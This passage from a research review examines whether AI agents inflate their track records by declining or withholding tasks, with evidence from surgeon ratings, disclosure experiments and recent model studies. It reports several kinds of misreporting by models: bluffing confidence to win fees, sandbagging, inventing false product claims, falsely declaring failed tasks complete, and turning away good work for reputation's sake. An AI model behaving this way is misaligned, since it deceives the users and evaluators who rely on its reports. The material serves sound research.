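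Courty and Marschke (2004) found clearer signs of manipulation at a later stage of the same programme. An agency had some freedom over when to report that a trainee had finished, and the trainee's employment status on that date went into its record. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* shows that agencies timed these reports to increase their awards, and that this made the training less effective. The awards followed published formulas, so the motive is easier to identify than in the surgeons' case. But agencies were paid for hitting a target, so they would have had the same reason to time their reports even if everybody already knew how good they were.

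The two studies also show that it matters where in the process selection happens. The caseworkers who met applicants resisted the incentive, but the agency responded to it through paperwork. An incentive may therefore change which results are counted even if it doesn't change which tasks someone accepts.

### How people read a record with gaps

Selection would do little harm if readers allowed for it. Grossman and Milgrom argued that buyers do this by treating a seller's silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

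Senders mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. If they had revealed every 3, 4 and 5 and hidden every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers would have averaged 1.5, while a receiver who ignored the selection would have guessed 3. Many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld, though feedback over repeated rounds could correct this. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and on average they judged the receivers correctly.

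A buyer of AI agents may get little useful feedback, because she might choose a vendor only once a year and never learn the figure another vendor declined to publish.

In that game, the receiver at least knew that the sender had stayed silent. Often, people have no sign that information is missing. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, gave people an estimation task in which a rule they knew determined which information they saw, so they could infer something about the rest. Some corrected for the selection completely, but many gave exactly the answer they would have given if the missing information had never existed.

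In a small invented example, a person has to estimate the average of the six numbers 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. She sees only the three above 100, which average 130, but she knows that there are three others below 100. If she also knows that numbers below 100 average 70, she can combine the two groups and get the right answer, 100. Someone who ignores the unseen numbers would answer 130.

In the published version of the study, Enke concludes that a substantial fraction of participants used this rule of thumb, assuming that the average of what they saw was the average of everything. These participants closely match the naive evaluator of an agent's record, while those who corrected completely resemble the evaluator who allows for hidden refusals. A market may therefore contain both kinds of evaluator, and the average belief can be only slightly too high even when a large group is badly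 misled.

Both experiments used a simpler selection rule than those found in real life. A participant could know that only low numbers were missing, whereas a patient reading a surgeon's death rate does not know how many people the surgeon refused or how ill they were. Professional buyers may be more careful than experimental participants, but they would also face a harder problem.

### From surgeons to AI agents

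Hospitals had to report every diagnosis to the English bowel-cancer register, which made it possible to check for refusals. A comparable register for an AI agent would list every request that reached the product, including those the product's rules sent to a human. The experiments on readers also apply with little change, because people read agents' records too.

The surgeons' motive is harder to transfer to AI agents. A surgeon examines the patient, decides whether to operate and bears the consequences under her own name for the rest of her career. With an AI agent, the model and the companies behind it usually divide these roles. Even surgeons, who have all three, did not always respond to ratings by turning patients away. This is a reason to expect weaker effects in AI agents unless training or instructions supply the incentive.

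Bad luck, one of the surgeons' reasons for caution, should also matter little for an agent that completes many tasks. If a surgeon's true failure rate is 2%, luck alone gives the observed rate over 100 operations a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. For an agent with the same true rate over 10,000 independent tasks, the standard deviation is 0.14 points. More tasks don't help with difficulty that the evaluator fails to measure. If a benchmark or a customer underestimates how hard certain tasks are, an agent that accepts them will look worse than it is, however many it completes.

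Task selection may also depend on whether the record belongs to an individual or an organization. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, points out that a hospital can improve its own score by matching each patient to the most suitable surgeon, while a surgeon with an individual score may prefer to avoid risky patients. Similarly, a vendor that runs several models and is rated on its product as a whole can protect its record by sending hard tasks to its strongest model instead of declining them. The owner of a weaker agent has more reason to keep it away from hard tasks if a marketplace rates each agent separately.

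## Experiments on whether models can tell which tasks they will fail

To raise its success rate by declining tasks, an AI agent must be able to predict which ones it is likely to fail, just as a surgeon who turns away risky patients to protect her record must recognize which ones are risky. If the agent's predictions were no better than chance, declining tasks would, on average, leave its success rate unchanged.

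### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it succeeds. A well-calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks on which it gives itself an 80% chance of success, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success on five tasks before it starts. It gives 90%, 80% and 60% for three tasks that it completes, and 70% and 50% for two that it fails. Its estimates average 70%, but it completes only 60% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

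*Discrimination* is an agent's ability to tell the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each completed task is paired with each failed one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the completed task had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. This agent has 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, and five are in the right order (the exception pairs the 60% success with the 70% failure), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect discrimination gives 1, and random estimates give 0.5 on average.

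An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail, and vice versa. Suppose an agent succeeds at three of five tasks. If it stated 60% for all five, its calibration would be perfect, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would have no basis for choosing among them. If it stated 99% for the three successes and 98% for the two failures, it would be very overconfident, yet it could get a flawless record by declining everything below 99%. An agent therefore needs discrimination to select tasks that improve its record. Calibration matters more for prudent refusal, which depends on the true chance of success.

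### A contractor with nine offers

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured both abilities in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now at least a year old.

Barkan and colleagues' first experiment used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, though, so their estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from those they failed. Only the Claude models seemed to become both less overconfident and better at separating these tasks as they became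 more capable.

The second experiment more closely resembles an agent choosing its work. A model played a software contractor and was offered nine programming tasks, one at a time. It could decline a task or accept it, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. It gave an estimate with each decision, and could see its earlier offers, decisions and results. Half the tasks came from a set of 271 that every model had solved beforehand, and half from a set of 193 that every model had failed. Each model played through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. On average, accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn 50 cents per offer.

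Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many offers, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half, the ideal share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but every model remained somewhat overconfident.

The gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. Barkan and colleagues found that Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve with experience, and that the other successful models became only slightly better at telling good offers from bad. In an invented example, a model gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It can solve 50 of 100 offers, including 32 of the 50 it rates itself most likely to solve. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only those 50, it earns 32 − 18 = $14 and its observed success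 rate rises from 50% to 64%, although it is no better at programming or at predicting which tasks it can solve.

The models chose almost rationally given their estimates. They nearly always accepted an offer if their estimated chance of success exceeded a cutoff, and declined it otherwise. With $1 at stake either way, a risk-neutral contractor would set the cutoff at 50%. The models behaved as if they were risk-averse, with a higher cutoff, so a modest fall in confidence led them to decline many more offers. Their bad decisions came from estimates that were too high. The stated estimates predicted the decisions well here, although a model might state a confidence different from the one that guides its choices, particularly if it gains by doing so.

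The choice was probably easier than it would be in practice. The experiment left out the 676 tasks that some models had solved and others had not, so a model only had to recognize which tasks are hard for all models, without knowing its own strengths. The models were also instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and a deployed agent may never get that instruction. Because the models earned money for each result, the experiment shows whether they can select tasks, but not whether they would do so for the sake of a reputation.

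Overconfidence also makes it hard for a model to achieve a particular record on purpose. Barkan and colleagues discuss *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model aims to score 45%, estimates that it could solve 90% of the questions, and so deliberately answers half of those incorrectly. If it can really solve only 60%, it will score 30%. Barkan and colleagues think the models they tested would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice.

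### Doubts during the work

An agent that cannot predict failure at the start might still notice later that it is failing and give up, which improves its record if the seller leaves out unfinished work. Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of succeeding.

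Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only four models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

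Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, with newer models and 100 harder programming tasks. The agents' confidence fell during the work on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell about as much on the tasks they completed as on those they failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate of 27%, and its AUROC was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Abandoning the tasks with the lowest estimates would therefore hardly have improved Claude's record.

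*Last Step Matters* (2026) examines five models on long tasks that required searching for information. The agents often dropped one line of search and began another, so low confidence halfway through a task might concern an approach they were about to abandon.

### Newer models

Kaddour and colleagues also had a second copy of the same model make estimates before the work began and after it was finished. This copy could read the project's code but not run it.

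| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate beforehand | AUROC beforehand | AUROC after seeing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, these AUROCs are imprecise. Claude's 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78, which includes chance. Still, seeing the finished code did not help any of the models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code made the models more confident. When the prompt told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, overconfidence fell for all three, but GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so they were no better at distinguishing the two.

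In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three other models the same kind of question about tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the other two, which are much smaller, by 22 to 41 points. All three gave lower estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their estimates fell less than their success rates did. Neither this study nor the one by Kaddour and colleagues repeated the contract experiment.

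*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers asked the models how confident they were after each task, so the findings are more relevant to which results an agent could withhold than to which tasks it could decline. Calibration improved noticeably over time. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team writes that discrimination "stagnates".

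A model's calibration can improve even if it gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. A model that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 30 points if it completes 60% of its tasks, and perfectly calibrated if it completes 90%. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it completes from those it fails. Many agents also looked better calibrated after Rabanser and colleagues removed the tasks with errors, about half of the 50 in τ-bench's airline set, because the faulty answer keys had marked some correct work as wrong.

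### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

A model can get a high AUROC by telling hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't tell when a particular attempt will fail, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures these abilities separately for small, untrained agents doing household chores in a text simulation. AUROC in the first few steps was about 0.83 across different tasks, but among attempts at the same task it was at most 0.53 at the first step, close to chance or below it.

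An agent that wants to decline hard tasks only needs to judge which tasks are harder than others. But an evaluator who reads the same task descriptions can often judge this too. The agent then has little private information, and the evaluator can adjust for the tasks it declined. In Holmström's model, by contrast, the manager stops investing because she knows something about her projects that her employer cannot learn.

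An example from Suvarna and colleagues suggests that a model's estimate of its chance of success may depend little on its own ability. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The estimates were more accurate on another task, where Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

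Tasks that nobody could complete may be easier to spot. *CURA* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer, with a separate check on whether each task is feasible. The check rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no feasible ones. Yet the agent ended 64 of its 71 failed tasks by claiming that the work was complete.

### Training models to decline

A model may give an answer even when its confidence in that answer is low. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Without instructions about refusing, the models almost never gave up, however hard the puzzle. When the prompt encouraged them to admit defeat, some did. With this prompt, 20% of Qwen3-32B's responses were still answers to puzzles it usually got wrong, and 3.4% were refusals of puzzles it usually got right.

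Guan and colleagues then trained two smaller models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of a right answer is below 50%, as in the earlier rule for prudent refusal. The models refused too rarely to learn from their own refusals, so Guan and colleagues also rewrote failed attempts as refusals and added them to the training. The share of unsolved puzzles that the models answered wrongly instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Both models solved about as many puzzles as before.

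In that experiment, a model could work on a puzzle before giving up. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, a model has to choose whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system before attempting an answer. Prompts alone did not produce reliable choices. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve in at least one of five attempts. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had chosen to attempt every problem. Reinforcement learning raised the share of right choices to 87.8% and left the model's mathematical ability intact, whereas training it simply to output the right choice destroyed most of that ability.

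These are small models on narrow sets of problems, but the results suggest that poor foresight is partly a matter of training.

### How often current models guess

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge that originally had 6,000 questions. It penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

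Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 guess on 4% of the questions they cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% wrong, so its rate is roughly 57%. The two most knowledgeable models therefore guess more than half the time when they cannot answer correctly.

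A model can have a low rate without being good at telling which questions it will get wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. But willingness to guess greatly affects a model's track record. Leaving partial answers aside, Fable 5.2 answers about 91 of every 100 questions and gets 79 right, an observed success rate of 87%. If it guessed as rarely as the Gemini models and lost no right answers, it would answer about 80, and its success rate would rise to 99% without any gain in knowledge.

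### How far foresight can raise a success rate

The next table shows how much different levels of discrimination help an agent that would complete half of the tasks offered to it. The values hold if the agent's estimates for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Success rate if it accepts the better half of tasks | Share of tasks it could accept with a 95% success rate |
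|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.6 | 57% | Practically none |
| 0.7 | 64% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 22% |

The last column depends heavily on the assumed curves, the middle one less so. Kaddour and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 for predictions made before the work began. At those values, an agent that declined half its tasks would raise a 50% success rate to between 52% and 60%. An agent that predicts its failures this poorly could not raise a mediocre record to 95% by choosing its own tasks. It could improve its record much more if the tasks ranged from trivial to hopeless, because even a rough sense of difficulty would then give a high AUROC.

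A vendor or operator can count an agent's past failures by type of task and write a rule that sends the worst types to a human. This works even if the model can't predict any of its own failures. For example, a rule that kept Devin away from performance work would raise its overall merge rate on GitHub.

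## Experiments in which a model's future work depends on its reputation

In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, a model earned or lost money on each task, but its results did not affect later offers. When an agent has a reputation, a failure may also reduce the work it is offered later. Three studies from 2026 put language models in that situation and examined how a model reports its confidence, how models compete for jobs, and whether a model stops making false claims when complaints lower its rating.

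### A game about reported confidence

Arghal and colleagues call their model the Confidence Game. A user has a task worth $1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but costs her 50 cents in effort, or she can pay an agent 10 cents, whether or not the agent succeeds. Doing it herself leaves her with 50 cents, so she wants to delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

Each task is either easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and only the agent knows which. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate. Able agents receive easy tasks 80% of the time and weak agents 20%. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic ones report whatever earns the most fees over two rounds. The user knows neither the agent's ability nor its honesty, and she sees a result only if she delegates. An agent can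 therefore avoid a visible failure by reporting low confidence, but it gives up the fee.

If the user believed every report, she would delegate whenever the agent reported high confidence and would attribute any failure to bad luck, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed. Its claim would even make it seem more able, since able agents receive more easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium.

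The next table shows what happens if the user instead expects strategic agents to claim high confidence every time. She initially gives the agent a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of being able.

| What the user sees | Belief that the agent is honest | Belief that it is able | Will she delegate on a high report next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| High report, then success | 0.46 | 0.75 | Yes |
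| High report, then failure | 0.13 | 0.36 | No |
| Low report | 1.00 | 0.20 | Yes |

A success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents give high reports more often than honest ones do. A low report proves that the agent is honest but suggests that it is weak.

A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff, which earns the fee now but leaves only a 15% chance of a fee in the next round. If it admits that the task is hard, it earns nothing now but is sure of the next fee. Bluffing is worthwhile if the agent puts more than about 46% of the total weight on the first fee. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. If strategic agents never bluffed, the user would forgive every failure, so bluffing would not put the next fee at risk. If they always bluffed, she would stop trusting an agent after one failure. An agent with a strong enough reputation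 keeps the user's trust even after a failure, so it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

### Why under-reporting needs a dishonest majority

An agent could also report low confidence on an easy task to avoid the 15% chance that the user will see it fail. But it would then lose a fee that it would probably have earned without harming its reputation. The agent benefits from this only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one.

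Let h be the share of honest agents, and suppose strategic agents report high confidence on a fraction a of easy tasks and a fraction b of hard ones. Agents as a whole then report high confidence on h + (1 − h)a of easy tasks and (1 − h)b of hard tasks. A low report is at least as good a sign as a high one only if the second figure is at least as large as the first, which requires

b − a ≥ h / (1 − h).

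The left side of the inequality cannot exceed 1, so h, the share of honest agents, cannot exceed one half. If a quarter of agents were honest, strategic agents would have to claim high confidence on hard tasks at least 33 percentage points more often than on easy ones. In the equilibria that Arghal and colleagues found, fewer than half of agents are honest, and strategic agents report every easy task as hard and some hard tasks as easy.

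In Ely and Välimäki's market, by contrast, one dishonest mechanic in 100 was enough to make honest ones avoid necessary repairs. Honest mechanics could act against their customers' interests to protect their reputations, whereas honest agents in the Confidence Game tell the truth by assumption.

### How one model played

Arghal and colleagues tested a single model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and run. In the prompt, they gave the model the true chance of success on each task, the user's current beliefs and the weight on each round's fee. They also told it that it was an able, strategic agent, that its reports need not be true, and that it should maximize its fees. Before choosing a report, the model had to estimate what each option would earn in both rounds. They recorded its first-round reports in 100 situations, each with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks.

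The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. In the situations where the user could trust it at the start, it bluffed on hard tasks at these rates:

| Weight on the first fee | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust would survive a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Trust would survive a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A failure would end trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
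| A failure would end trust: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The averages in the last two rows match closely partly by coincidence. Below the 46% threshold, the theoretical rate ranges from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, but the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%.

The model bluffed less than a perfectly calculating agent would have, apparently because it gave too much weight to its reputation. When its next fee was certain whatever it reported, it expected to earn only 44% of that fee on average. In situations where the user would always have delegated, it estimated that a high report would win the current task only 68% of the time. When it estimated that one report would earn more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. Concern for reputation therefore seems to have made the model more honest about hard tasks, which the user was better off doing herself.

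The model reported low confidence on only 33 of roughly 2,000 easy tasks. In 31 of those, it had estimated that a low report would earn it more in the next round. These reports are the experiment's closest example of an agent turning away good work for the sake of its reputation. Arghal and colleagues classify 21 of the 33 as mistakes and seven as the agent's best choice, and say such reports were too rare to test their theory of under-reporting.

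The rate of bluffing also depended on the prompt. It ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings, and the main result comes from the wording with the lowest rate. Because the prompt told the model to pursue fees, the experiment can't show whether the model would exaggerate without an explicit incentive.

### Real questions and the cost to users

In a second experiment, gpt-oss-120b answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues asked each question once on its own and once as part of the game, which produced 1,088 pairs of answers.

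| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The overconfidence gap doubled. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy and the rest from higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. It dropped by a similar amount when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason.

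The loss of discrimination is better evidence that the incentive distorted the reports. The model's confidence differed only half as much between right and wrong answers in the game as when it was asked plainly. Of the questions where its plain estimate was below 60%, it reported at least 60% in the game on 65% of them. Some of those estimates would probably have risen if the model had simply been asked again, since a low first estimate is partly due to chance.

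Exaggeration is costly because, on average, delegating a hard task leaves the user 45 cents worse off than doing it herself, while delegating an easy one leaves her only 25 cents better off. Suppose she has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. With an honest agent, she delegates the easy ones and gains $12.50. If the agent instead reports as gpt-oss-120b did and she believes every report, she delegates about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones and ends up 31 cents worse off than with no agent. If she knew how often the agent exaggerated, she would stop delegating, because a high report would no longer be strong enough evidence that a task is easy. She would avoid the 31-cent loss but still miss the $12.50 she would have gained with an honest agent.

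Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user loses 68% of the possible gains from delegation, averaged over their 100 situations, which include both honest and strategic agents. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the agent reported. These figures cover two rounds, but the experiment measured only the first. For the second, the researchers assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence, as the theory predicts. About two-thirds of the loss occurs in this second round.

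The distortion in this experiment favours winning work. The agent earned a fee for every delegated task, whether or not it succeeded, so it immediately lost money by turning work away. Holmström's manager, by contrast, earns the same salary this year whether or not she proposes a project, so she is free to decline one to protect her reputation.

### A simulated job market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates the kind of labour market that Zhang and colleagues had described. In this market, called AI-Work, agents compete for up to 16 jobs of four types in each of 100 rounds. Each round, an agent either trains one skill or bids on up to five jobs, naming a price for each, and it can win at most three. Clients favour agents with high ratings and low prices. They pay the agreed price however well the agent does the work, so an agent that does poor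 work loses only future jobs.

Each agent has a separate rating for each job type. After a job of quality y, between 0 and 1, the market updates two running totals, one for good work (r) and one for bad work (s):

r becomes λr + y, and s becomes λs + (1 − y).

The rating is then

(r + Wa) / (r + s + W),

where a is the average quality of the last five results of that type from any agent. In the main runs, λ was 0.5, which halves the weight of old results at each update, and W was 1. The market multiplies the rating by five to show it as stars.

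A new agent starts with 2.5 stars. If its first job has a quality of 0.4, its rating becomes (0.4 + 0.5) / (1 + 1) = 0.45, or 2.25 stars. After many jobs, its rating is two-thirds its own results and one-third the market average.

The formula excludes jobs the agent never bid for, so the rating resembles a success rate on accepted tasks. But the agents had almost nothing to gain from being selective. In the main runs, the quality of an agent's work depended only on its skill at that type of job and a small amount of luck. Jobs of the same type differed in budget but not in difficulty, so an agent could not raise its rating by choosing easier ones. Chiu and colleagues do not report testing whether agents passed over jobs to protect their ratings.

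The experiment compared eight language models with two fixed rules. The "greedy" rule bids 80% of the budget on the jobs with the biggest budgets, and the "specialist" rule follows a fixed order of preference and bids 90%. The table gives averages over 10 runs for the two rules and four of the models.

| Agent | Share of all earnings | Average rating | Best rating in any job type | Winning price as share of budget | Bids won |
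|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 4.6 | 55% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 4.4 | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 4.5 | 73% | 53% |
| Specialist rule | 7.1% | 2.82 | 4.4 | 91% | 34% |
| Greedy rule | 5.2% | 3.33 | 3.9 | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 3.9 | 86% | 19% |

GPT-5 earned almost three times as much as the greedy rule, although its average rating was half a star lower. The lower average is weak evidence that reputation hardly mattered, because it includes job types in which GPT-5 seldom worked. GPT-5 concentrated on a few types and reached 4.4 stars in its best one, while the greedy rule spread its bids and never averaged above 3.9.

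Clients scored each bid as rating^0.6 × (budget/price)^0.4. At their average ratings and usual winning prices, GPT-5 would score 0.80 and the greedy rule 0.86. At their best ratings, GPT-5 would score 1.04 and the greedy rule 0.94, because GPT-5 had both the better rating and the lower price in its strongest type of work.

Paying clients also contributed little to the greedy rule's average rating. An agent that bid but won no work received free training in the skill it had tried to sell, and the market then tested that skill and counted the result towards the agent's rating. Since the greedy rule lost 78% of its bids, it probably earned many of its stars from these tests.

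### Investing in a rating

The agents in AI-Work could improve their ratings by training, but training meant giving up a round's income. With flat fees, the only benefit of better work was a better rating, yet the agents still trained in 19% of rounds across several versions of the market. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, the share rose to 24% on average, though not in every version. Reputation alone was therefore enough to make the models invest in their skills, as it makes managers work harder in Holmström's model of effort.

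Models also trained more when training meant giving up less pay. Chiu and colleagues simulated recessions in which most jobs disappeared and the rest paid about $1. Agents whose prompt told them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead trained in 25% of rounds during a recession, compared with 9% at other times.

In a separate comparison with every language-model agent running on GPT-5, this prompt raised an agent's share of earnings to 14.3%, compared with 9–10% for two standard prompts. Of the prompt's three parts, self-assessment contributed most, adding 4.6 percentage points to market share. The agents used it to choose prices, specialities and times to train, the choices the market rewarded. A market with easy and hard jobs of the same type might also have rewarded them for using it to avoid jobs they would probably fail.

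### When complaints cost sales

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different way of protecting a rating. Their agents were merchants that wrote product listings, and the misconduct was inventing features to attract buyers. Telling the agents to be honest did little, as 63–80% of the claims they added under competition were still false.

The platform in the study can't check whether a claim is true. It sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied customers who complain by mistake, and it lowers a merchant's rating by

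c(1 + λR) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, R is the merchant's current rating from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5%, is slightly above the rate that an honest merchant could expect. The factor λ, about 3.6 here and unrelated to the one in AI-Work, makes the penalty for the same complaints 4.6 times as large at the top rating as at the bottom. Yang and colleagues chose it because they assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less often.

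Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, but only 89% without the allowance. A rating system without such an allowance could also push agents to decline risky tasks, as fear of bad luck may lead surgeons to decline risky operations.

Yang and colleagues compared four groups to see why the merchants changed their behaviour. One faced no penalty, and another faced no penalty but received a neutral note asking it to reflect on its work. A third faced the penalty and received the neutral note at the same times. The last faced the penalty and, after its rating fell, received a note telling it to watch its rating and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. That note did not mention honesty or false claims.

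The neutral note had almost no effect, with or without the penalty. When the pointed note stayed in memory for the rest of the run, the share of false claims fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that invented the most. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Merchants that didn't keep the note in memory began inventing features again once their ratings recovered.

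Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that when the note appeared every round, merchants became more honest even if there was no penalty for lying. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the increase in honesty, and the penalty may mainly have determined when the note appeared. In another test, the prompt in every round included an explanation of how false claims lower ratings and sales. The models often cited this link in their reasoning, but about half of the claims they added were still false.

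A model may therefore not change its behavior when its rating falls, even if the rating affects its sales. If an operator tells an agent that its rating matters, the agent may talk about the rating without acting any differently.

### An experiment on refusals

None of these three studies varied only whether refusals count in a published score. An experiment that did so would show whether models decline tasks to protect their records, and researchers could build it from parts of these studies.

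Every agent would start with the same record of 57 successes on 60 offered tasks (95%), with no refusals. It would then receive new offers, each with a stated chance of success as in the Confidence Game, and would gain $1 for each success and lose $1 for each failure. Researchers would randomly assign each agent to one of three groups. The first group would have no published score, the second would be scored on successes divided by accepted tasks, and the third on successes divided by offered tasks. In the two groups with scores, a higher score would bring more offers later.

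Suppose the extra offers make each percentage point of the score worth $1. If the chance of success on the next task is p, accepting it earns 2p − 1 on average and moves the score to (57 + p)/61 in either scored group. Declining leaves the score at 95% if only accepted tasks count, but lowers it to 57/61, or 93.4%, if all offers count. An agent that wanted to earn as much as possible would then use these cutoffs:

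| Published score | Lowest chance of success worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Successes ÷ accepted tasks | 70% |
| Successes ÷ offered tasks | 27% |

Tasks with a 60% chance of success would separate cherry-picking from prudence, because only an agent protecting its success rate on accepted tasks would decline them. The opposite problem could be tested with tasks that have a 40% chance, which only an agent trying to avoid a recorded refusal would accept. If models declined 30% of the tasks with a 60% chance in one group and 40% in another, about 360 independent decisions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference; Arghal and colleagues collected about 4,000 decisions.

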